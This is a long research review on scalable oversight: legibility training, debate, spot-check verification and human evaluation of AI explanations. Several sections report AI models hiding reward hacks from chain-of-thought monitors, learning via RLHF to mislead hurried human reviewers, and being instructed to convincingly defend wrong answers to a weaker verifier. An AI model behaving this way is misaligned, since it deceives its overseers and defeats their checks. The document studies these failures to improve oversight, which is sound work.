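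A similar tension seems to exist in models not trained for legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) showed weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. They compared 12 openly available models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness to the weaker models. Across all 12, though, higher accuracy was only weakly linked to lower usefulness, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first for usefulness.

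Roytburg and colleagues also found that the more useful reasoning tended to be long and repetitive, so it would be little help to a contractor with 45 seconds. The test didn't involve deception either, since it used only reasoning that had led to right answers. Its scores partly predicted how well weak models could check reasoning in maths and logic, but were less informative for factual questions.

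Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate of the tax might be too pessimistic, because their prover used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. People rarely do this with hard problems. A mathematician, for example, does rough work first and then writes a clean proof that leaves out the dead ends. The researchers suggested splitting the work between two models, one to find the answer in whatever way works best and another to write it up.

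### A separate translator

Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get right answers, and then stopped training it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a small verifier. A sneaky translator tries to convince the verifier of a wrong answer, and is given the right one so that it knows what to avoid. They proved a version of the equilibrium theorem for this game, under similar assumptions. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution when it is right. The prover no longer has to be right on every problem.

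They used fairly small models and 16,000 grade-school problems, and tested the result on 1,024 others:

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation cost about one right answer in the whole test. The translator kept the solver's answer, right or wrong, 99.8% of the time.

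This shows that rewriting need not lower accuracy, though a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would also have scored 57.0%. The result matters only if the translations are easier to check, and the evidence for that is thin. Kim and Lee did no tests with people, but they noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

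The 22.3% may also make the ordinary game look worse than it is. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the game reduced the prover's right answers by about a quarter, compared with more than half here. Kim and Lee suggest the drop may have a cause other than the game, because their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, whereas the translator started from a finished solution.

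### What the translator leaves behind

Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than the usual meaning, because their training never compares the translator's steps with the solver's.

In the lemonade problem from the earlier experiment, Alex makes 120 glasses and sells 60% of them. A solver might subtract 60 from 120, then subtract another 12 for no good reason and arrive at 48. The translator could write that 40% of the glasses remain and that 40% of 120 is 48. This translation is correct and easy to check, but it doesn't show that the solver was lucky, so it could mislead anyone deciding whether to trust the solver with other problems.

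When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the translator still has to argue for the solver's answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge that in these cases the faithful translator is doing the sneaky translator's job. Their reward scheme never gives a positive reward for translating a wrong answer, which should reduce the damage, but the translator has no way to decline. A translator that could report finding no good argument for the solver's answer would probably be more useful to a reviewer, although it would have to be capable enough to notice.

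### Google's accidental experiment

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that during one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, earns the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that prints the expected answers to the tests.

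Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives detailed figures for the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not lead to a Google product. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

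Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the model's thoughts. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is fairly strong evidence that the penalty had caused it to stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

OpenAI researchers had reported something similar the year before in *CoT Monitoring*. They found that GPT-4o could spot a stronger model's shortcuts by reading its reasoning. When they also used such a monitor to set the stronger model's reward, a small amount of training improved its behaviour. But under enough optimization pressure, models learned to hide their intentions and the monitor became less useful, as the commentary *The Most Forbidden Technique* explains.

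### Writing to please a checker

These results are relevant to prover-verifier games, which also reward a model for text that a checker scores highly. Kirchner and colleagues ran into a version of the problem in one comparison, where they rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy fell below 20% while its scores went up. The main version of the game has two protections against this, both of which require known answers. The reward also depends on whether the answer is right, and each new verifier trains on wrong solutions that earlier verifiers scored highly.

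Pressure from a checker seems much safer when the text is an argument that the checker can test than when it is the model's own account of its behaviour. A reader can test the claim that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25 without trusting whoever wrote it. If a prover leaves that step out, the conclusion no longer follows, and a careful verifier can reject the solution for the gap. But a model can avoid a penalty on confessions by leaving out a sentence, and the rest of its reasoning reads just as well without it.

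Chain of thought is often both at once, which is a good reason to keep the two apart, as Kim and Lee did. They trained only the translator against the checker, so the solver's rough work is unchanged and can still be read for shortcuts. Using two models may be important. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated, but did not penalise its reasoning. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning as well. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the experiment used a single task where cheating took hardly any thought, and a reward designed to produce the effect, so it may not happen as readily in practice. If it does, a developer who trains one model to write clear final answers could also lose the honest rough work, even without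 training on it directly.

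## Do written explanations help people judge AI answers correctly?

In Kirchner and colleagues' study, contractors judged solutions accurately when a model had been trained to write them for a weaker checker. Most experiments on AI explanations have tested explanations from models without this training, and the results are much more mixed.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it makes the answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system also highlights a route, they can trace it in seconds. Tracing can confirm the answer but can't refute it, because another route may exist even if the highlighted one runs through a wall. Whether one highlighted route is enough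 also depends on the question. If the system says which of three exits is nearest but highlights only the route to that one, the person still has to find the shortest routes to the other two.

Many explanations show what influenced an answer without showing whether it is correct. A system that rates a film review as positive might highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise may have produced the rating, but the reviewer could still have gone on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld therefore think that for a single decision it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to what produced the answer.

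Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies and asked whether a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. In 21 comparisons, the pair did not. In three it did, but the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. In the other five, the explanation seemed to help, and these were the only comparisons in which Fok and Weld judged that it let people verify the answer. However, they made that judgment themselves when the results were already known. Of the 21 failures, 17 involved lists or highlights of influential features, which are quite different from a written argument.

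### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested written explanations on 80 crowdworkers. Each judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5, both, or GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim.

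People with explanations judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for people with passages and 59% for people with no help. They took about one minute per claim, while people with passages took two and a half. Explanations look better on these averages, but the results were very different for the 22% of claims on which GPT-3.5's explanations reached the wrong verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
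|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People judged answers less accurately with a wrong explanation than with no help. On these figures, showing people explanations works better than showing them passages only if the explanations are right more than about 70% of the time. This assumes that readers behave the same way however often the explanations are right.

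GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but later work supports the preference for evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that fact-checkers relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, but more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Both results fit Fok and Weld's argument, since a source gives readers something to check the answer against.

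Training can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. For the passages, they tried two rewards, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one based on chatbot users' general preferences.

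| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct than before. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. These programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which training had made the programs more likely to pass. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

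To imitate the evaluators' habits in the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which were much like the ones evaluators wrote themselves. Models trained for real correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong. The models in the study were small even for 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but any developer who trains a model on the approval of hurried reviewers creates the same incentive.

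### Following an argument and finding its flaw

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used a newer model, DeepSeek R1, and problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject matter, but they mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

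| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. That is an improvement, so the results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments really help. The seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments on wrong answers could be chance, because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people. In every group, people accepted roughly half of the wrong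 answers.

The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5% of the time, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted more answers than when they didn't (86.7% versus 35.6%) and, if anything, judged them less accurately (55.8% versus 66.7% correct).

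Everything a reader needs to follow an argument is on the page, but finding a flaw often takes a fact or example that the argument leaves out. Suppose an AI system argues that any whole number divisible by both 4 and 6 must be divisible by 4 × 6 = 24. The argument is easy to follow, and the same reasoning gives a true conclusion for 4 and 9. But 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 and not by 24, and the reader has to think of that example themselves. The argument omits a check that the two divisors have no common factor greater than 1, which is true of 4 and 9 but not of 4 and 6.

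Missing steps seem especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers looked for errors in chains of reasoning, and omissions were the type they caught least often. Readers may assume that a missing step was too obvious to write down. People who overlooked a flaw also kept trusting the model.

People also don't reliably prefer the format that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, some with a single planted error. The most popular format, preferred by 26%, was a plan followed by the steps that carried it out. With this format, participants located 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions. With plain step-by-step solutions, which 22% preferred, they located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in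 7.7% of the correct solutions.

The difference in how often participants located errors is large enough to take seriously, but the difference in false alarms may be due to only a few people, because each participant judged each format only once. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so a correct version could reveal the error in another. Reviewers outside an experiment rarely have that advantage and would probably find fewer errors.

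### Expert reviewers

Specialists ought to do better because they can compare an explanation with what they already know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans, with no upper time limit. Some worked alone. Others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the radiologists who worked alone and 7.2 above those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

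Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its mistakes. But radiologists who saw the reasoning still followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, a figure based on only four cases. Those who saw only a diagnosis did no worse, following between 25% and 31%. The reasoning compares well only with the ranked list, whose readers followed a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. Part of the reasoning's advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where the three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

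Expertise only partly protects people against bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong rather than right, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

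More explanation doesn't necessarily help people when an AI's suggestions are biased. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and additional reasoning from the model didn't restore it.

A heart-disease trial was more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model. They usually caught such errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model's help. They described many of the fabrications as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. A doctor can check such details directly in the patient's records, so the result is consistent with Fok and Weld's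 view.

There is much less evidence about research, where the capability gap may be widest. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a literature survey, reports that peer reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts, and that training helped little. The survey found few comparable measurements for published proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem in mathematics. All eleven contained a nontrivial mistake that the company's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived revision.

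### Hearing the other side

A reader who doesn't think of the number 12 could still recognise its importance if someone else mentioned it. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In many experiments, that answer is wrong half the time.

Early results on debate were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate on questions about long passages. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that making the debaters more persuasive in this setting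 also made the judges more accurate.

Greater skill can have the opposite effect when the judge hears from only one adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which stronger advisers won more agreement and left judges less accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that Michael and colleagues traced many of the errors in their human consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can bring that evidence back, and when the judge can't see the source text, a well-chosen quotation can supply the missing information. But a reviewer who can't follow the mathematics in an argument has a different problem, because they already have the whole argument.

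Two newer experiments tested people on factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people who started with mainstream views, an adviser who argued against those views reduced accuracy from 65.5% to 52.6%.

Carro and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of their 507 participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could be chance with roughly a hundred people in each condition. Even after reading a debate between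 two very capable models, people choosing between two statements were right only 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Carro and colleagues also tested debate with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Researchers should therefore be careful about using a small model in place of a human reviewer, because a method that helps one may not help the other.

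Having one model write both sides, as Si and Palod did, takes fewer resources. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this made people more accurate when the ordinary explanation was wrong but less accurate when it was right. GPT-3.5 could argue convincingly for a false claim. For example, it stated that a baseball manager who ranked fifth in career wins ranked third, and some readers believed it.

### A test with two scores and a time limit

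A standard that requires reviewers to be able to check a piece of work needs a way to measure whether they can. Ratings of clarity or helpfulness are inadequate because people often prefer explanations that don't help them. Overall accuracy is also inadequate because it can be high even when a reviewer catches no errors. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are correct and one has a subtle error. A reviewer who accepts every paper is right 99% of the time, while one who accepts 95% of the correct papers and rejects 60% of the flawed ones is right only about 94.7% of the time.

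The test should report separately how often reviewers accept correct work (completeness) and how often they reject subtly wrong work (soundness). Reviewers who see only the answer should take the same test, to show how much the explanation helps. The test also needs enough flawed examples, because a reviewer who misses 10% of errors still has about a 4% chance of catching all 30 errors in a test.

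The choice of flawed examples matters at least as much as their number. If Wen and colleagues had tested their students only on the original model's mistakes, the students would have looked much more reliable than they were with the trained model. Planted errors are convenient because researchers know where they are, but they may not resemble the errors made by a model rewarded for convincing people.

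The time limit should match the time reviewers will have in practice. Allowing more time doesn't guarantee better judgements, since Si and colleagues found almost no relation between the time people spent on a claim and their accuracy.

Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this test. It counted wrong answers separately, set fixed time limits, and used errors from a model trained to win approval. But its models had about seven billion parameters, and its reviewers were students and freelancers. Reviewing proofs or safety analyses written by a current model would require specialists with days to spend on each one.

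## Can a person who makes mistakes reach a sound verdict by checking parts?

Few specialists can spend days on each result, so many reviewers will check only parts of the work, and they will make mistakes on some of those parts. Zhang and colleagues work out when such a reviewer can still reach a verdict with known error rates. In their model, an AI system makes a claim that stays fixed while a person questions it one part at a time.

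### How passed checks add up

The running example is the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the review starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule has to meet. In each round, they draw one requirement at random, ask the AI system for the relevant entries and compare them with the original records. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The number of rounds is limited because people get tired, and the organiser also rejects the schedule if the rounds run out first. They may ask for clarification, but that uses a round and adds no evidence.

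Anyone who applies the model has to supply three numbers:

- q, the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the reviewer carries it out correctly
- c, the lowest chance that the reviewer does carry it out correctly
- a, the lowest chance that an honest AI system's reply gives the reviewer what they need

The evidence starts at 1. Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes, a false claim passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and each pass multiplies the evidence by 1 divided by that figure. Suppose a schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, so q is 0.99, and the organiser gets 90% of checks right, so c is 0.9. The schedule then passes a check with probability at most 0.991, and each pass multiplies the evidence by only about 1.009. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule at 5% or less, the organiser waits until the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20, which takes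 332 passes.

The first guarantee is that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most the chosen 5%, whatever the AI system replies. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the evidence by 1/0.991 at most 99.1% of the time and otherwise sets it to zero, so the average evidence never exceeds 1. If the evidence reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average would exceed 1.

The second guarantee is a minimum chance of accepting a true claim. The chance that one round goes well is a times c, and multiplying these chances together for every round the review needs gives the minimum, provided the threshold can be reached. An organiser with time for only 20 rounds can't reach 332 passes, so they would reject every schedule, including good ones. They would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

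We can often get q from the structure of the task, as we can here. The other two numbers are harder to get because they describe how people and AI systems behave. An average success rate isn't enough for c, because c has to hold even when the AI system gives accurate replies in a confusing form.

Reviewers usually want to follow up anything that looks suspicious. The model still applies if they sometimes draw at random, but it includes no added benefit from following hunches. An organiser who draws at random in a fifth of rounds, on average, needs 1,663 passes.

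### Why more checks can make a review worse

Each extra check gives a reviewer another chance to catch a flaw, but also another chance to reject correct work by mistake. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them wrong. The reviewer always recognises the wrong step when they check it, but wrongly fails a sound step 1% of the time. They want at most a 5% chance of missing the flaw.

| How the reviewer checks | Checks needed | Chance that a fully correct argument survives |
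|---|---|---|
| Random steps, repeats allowed | 598 | 0.2% |
| Random steps, no repeats | 190 | 15% |
| Every step once | 200 | 13% |
| Random places, if the flaw shows in 10% of them | 29 | 75% |

If only one step is wrong, checking a sample of steps saves almost no work over reading the whole argument. If the same step can be drawn more than once, sampling takes nearly three times as much work as reading everything, and the reviewer will almost certainly reject a correct argument. If the flaw shows in 10% of places, 29 checks are enough. A reviewer who also misses half of the flaws in the places they check would need 59 checks, and would accept a correct argument 55% of the time.

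Zhang and colleagues use the term "effective region" for the review lengths that meet both error targets. When the error rates for each round don't depend on the length of the review, the limit on false acceptance sets the shortest length and the limit on false rejection sets the longest. In one of their examples, any length from two to eleven rounds meets both targets, but no length does for the schedule with 100 requirements.

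False rejections are easier to fix if they come from random slips. A reviewer could recheck any step they judge wrong and reject the argument only if they judge that step wrong twice. If the two checks were independent, a correct 200-step argument would pass a full reading about 98% of the time. But a second check does little for someone who has misunderstood the step, because they will probably misunderstand it again.

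### Five small checks or one large one

Splitting a review into parts can still help when one large check is hard to do accurately. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways, equal in total effort, to check the product of two 20 × 20 grids of numbers. The reviewer either multiplies the grids directly or runs Freivalds' randomised check five times. The reviewer should accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90%.

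| Method | Wrong product accepted, at most | Right product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five randomised checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Five is the only number of checks guaranteed to meet both targets. With four, the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.5%, and with six or more, the guaranteed chance of accepting a right product drops below 90%.

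This advantage depends on assumed numbers. Zhang and colleagues gave direct multiplication a "cognitive load" of 0.20 on a scale they devised. If they had chosen 0.10, direct multiplication would also have met both targets, with 3.4% and 96.6%. The 6.2% is also pessimistic, because it allows for a reviewer who gets the multiplication wrong and then always accepts the product. In practice, most people who made a mistake would get a different grid and reject the product.

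### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with two language models, using a set-up from *Trust but Verify*, and did no tests with human reviewers. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with a few subclaims. The other, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges its weakest part. The table counts an answer as accepted only if the prover never changed it. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the runs on Humanity's Last Exam used 513 questions.

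| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
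| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku was a useful verifier on the first set of questions. On the harder set, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones.

In two further tests on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers. In the first, Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6%). In the second, the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence should stay convincing. Haiku then accepted 18 (9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because honest mistakes occur mainly on hard questions, while the deception tests also included easy ones.

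These results provide little evidence about the two guarantees, because the verifier models did not sample at random from a fixed list or keep a running total of evidence, and they could accept an answer without asking any questions. The simulations also can't provide a value of c for people.

### Judging one step at a time

An older experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* by William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020), did use people. It tested factored evaluation, in which each judge sees a single step of an argument. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations pointing the other way. Each judge saw either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim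 with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely, much as Zhang and colleagues' reviewer rejects after one failed check.

The experiment covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones, with about four steps each and at least four judges per step. At the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. However, the researchers chose those settings after seeing the data. At two other settings, it was right 59% and 55% of the time, not much better than guessing. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

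The judges' assessments of single steps were too unreliable to combine. Sampling wasn't the problem, because the judges looked at every step. If sound steps passed independently of each other, accepting 10 of 24 true claims would mean each step passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a correct argument would pass all 29 checks only about 0.2% of the time.

Ought examined nine false claims accepted under the method and found that in eight cases judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that Ebert was excited to see it spread. Nothing showed that he was excited about the politics, and he was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't expose the gap because rebuttals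 had to be quotations, and no quotation states that something is missing.

Mistakes by the people who wrote the arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 wrongful rejections of true claims. Claims about film reviews are also vaguer than steps in a calculation. But people disagree about mathematical steps as well. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first wrong step in AI-written solutions. The experts hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even then, the researchers discarded about 30% of the AI-written solutions because no three out of five experts agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed 67% of the time on grade-school problems and 48% on the hardest olympiad-style ones. For correct solutions, the figures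 were 96% and 80%. These aren't error rates for single steps, since experts can agree that a solution is wrong and still disagree about where. Even so, an assumed error rate of 1% per step looks optimistic.

Layout can raise c. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check grade-school solutions of four to seven steps. The error detection rate was 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of how each number led to the next. People using the diagram were also slightly faster. But nine in ten of the solutions in the researchers' collection were flawed, so the study provides little evidence of how often people reject sound work.

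Measuring c on ordinary questions could also be misleading. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that people may be wrong about only a small share of the questions they normally meet, but a trained AI system may steer them towards those questions. Drawing steps at random from a fixed list offers some protection, but less if the AI system writes the steps, because it then decides what goes on the list.

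### Writing an argument for spot checks

A long argument can hide a flaw even from experts who know the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. In their simplest example, a test has shown that a very large number is not prime. A debater who insists it is prime can argue that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the opponent would have to find a factor to show which. In longer arguments of this kind, nearly every step a judge samples is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or if a few flaws would not overturn its conclusion.

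Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, make the second condition precise. They study computations that rely on many answers from people or from a database, and call a computation robust if getting a small share of those answers wrong can't change the result. In one of their protocols, the AI system commits to all the answers and proves that the result follows from them. The verifier then checks a few answers at random. If more than the permitted share are wrong, the verifier will probably find a wrong one, and if fewer are wrong, the errors can't change the result. For a permitted share of 10%, the 29 checks from the illustration keep the chance of missing an excessive share of errors below 5%, however long the computation is. This assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. There is no such shortcut in general when the result depends on every answer being right.

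A claim about 200 clinics shows how much robustness can help. An AI system reports that at least 100 of them met a target and lists 180 that did. If the claim is false, at least 81 of those 180 entries are wrong, or 45%. Six entries chosen at random would all be correct less than 3% of the time. If one failed check means rejection, a reviewer who wrongly fails 1% of correct entries would still accept a fully correct list about 94% of the time. That rule is too strict here, though, because the claim could be true even if the list contained a few mistakes.

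Repetition alone doesn't make an argument robust. An author might offer two separate 200-step proofs of a false theorem. Each must contain at least one wrong step, but two wrong steps in 400 are as hard to find by sampling as one in 200.

Requiring robustness means rejecting some correct work. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a form of debate that rejects arguments whose conclusions depend delicately on many subclaims, because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false. They consider this reasonable when fallible people judge the subclaims. The first version of their main theorem contained an error in the definition of this robustness condition, which three of them later found and corrected. Barnes and Christiano are less comfortable with rejecting correct work, since they believe many important decisions can't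 be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

A standard based on spot checks must therefore require the author to fix the claim and the full list of steps before the reviewer samples any of them. Each step must come with everything needed to judge it. The author must also explain why the steps together establish the conclusion. The reviewer should always check that explanation, because a gap there can undo the whole argument and people often miss gaps.

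The number of attempts also needs a limit. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers a single review of one claim, and a revised claim starts a new review. If an AI system submits 20 false claims, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, and the reviews are independent, it has about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

The most demanding requirement is that the author must show what share of the steps would be wrong if the conclusion were false. This share determines how many checks the reviewer needs. In an ordinary 200-step proof, a false conclusion guarantees only that at least one step is wrong. Someone or something therefore has to check all 200, unless the author can rewrite the proof so that any error spreads to many steps, as in a probabilistically checkable proof.

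## What does a computer-checked proof give a reader who cannot follow it?

A program can check all 200 steps of a proof without getting tired or skipping those that look obvious, as long as the author writes every step in a language the program can read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. Writing such proofs used to be slow. People spent about 20 work-years formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof is 13 million lines long, so hardly anyone will read it.

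### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof assistant. It treats a proof as a piece of data and the theorem as a description of the form that data must take. For example, the proof that two even numbers have an even sum is a function. Its inputs are two numbers and evidence that each is even, such as 6 = 2 × 3 and 10 = 2 × 5. Its output is evidence that their sum is even, here 16 = 2 × 8. Lean has to confirm that the function produces such evidence for every pair of even numbers, which it can do from the function's definition without trying any numbers.

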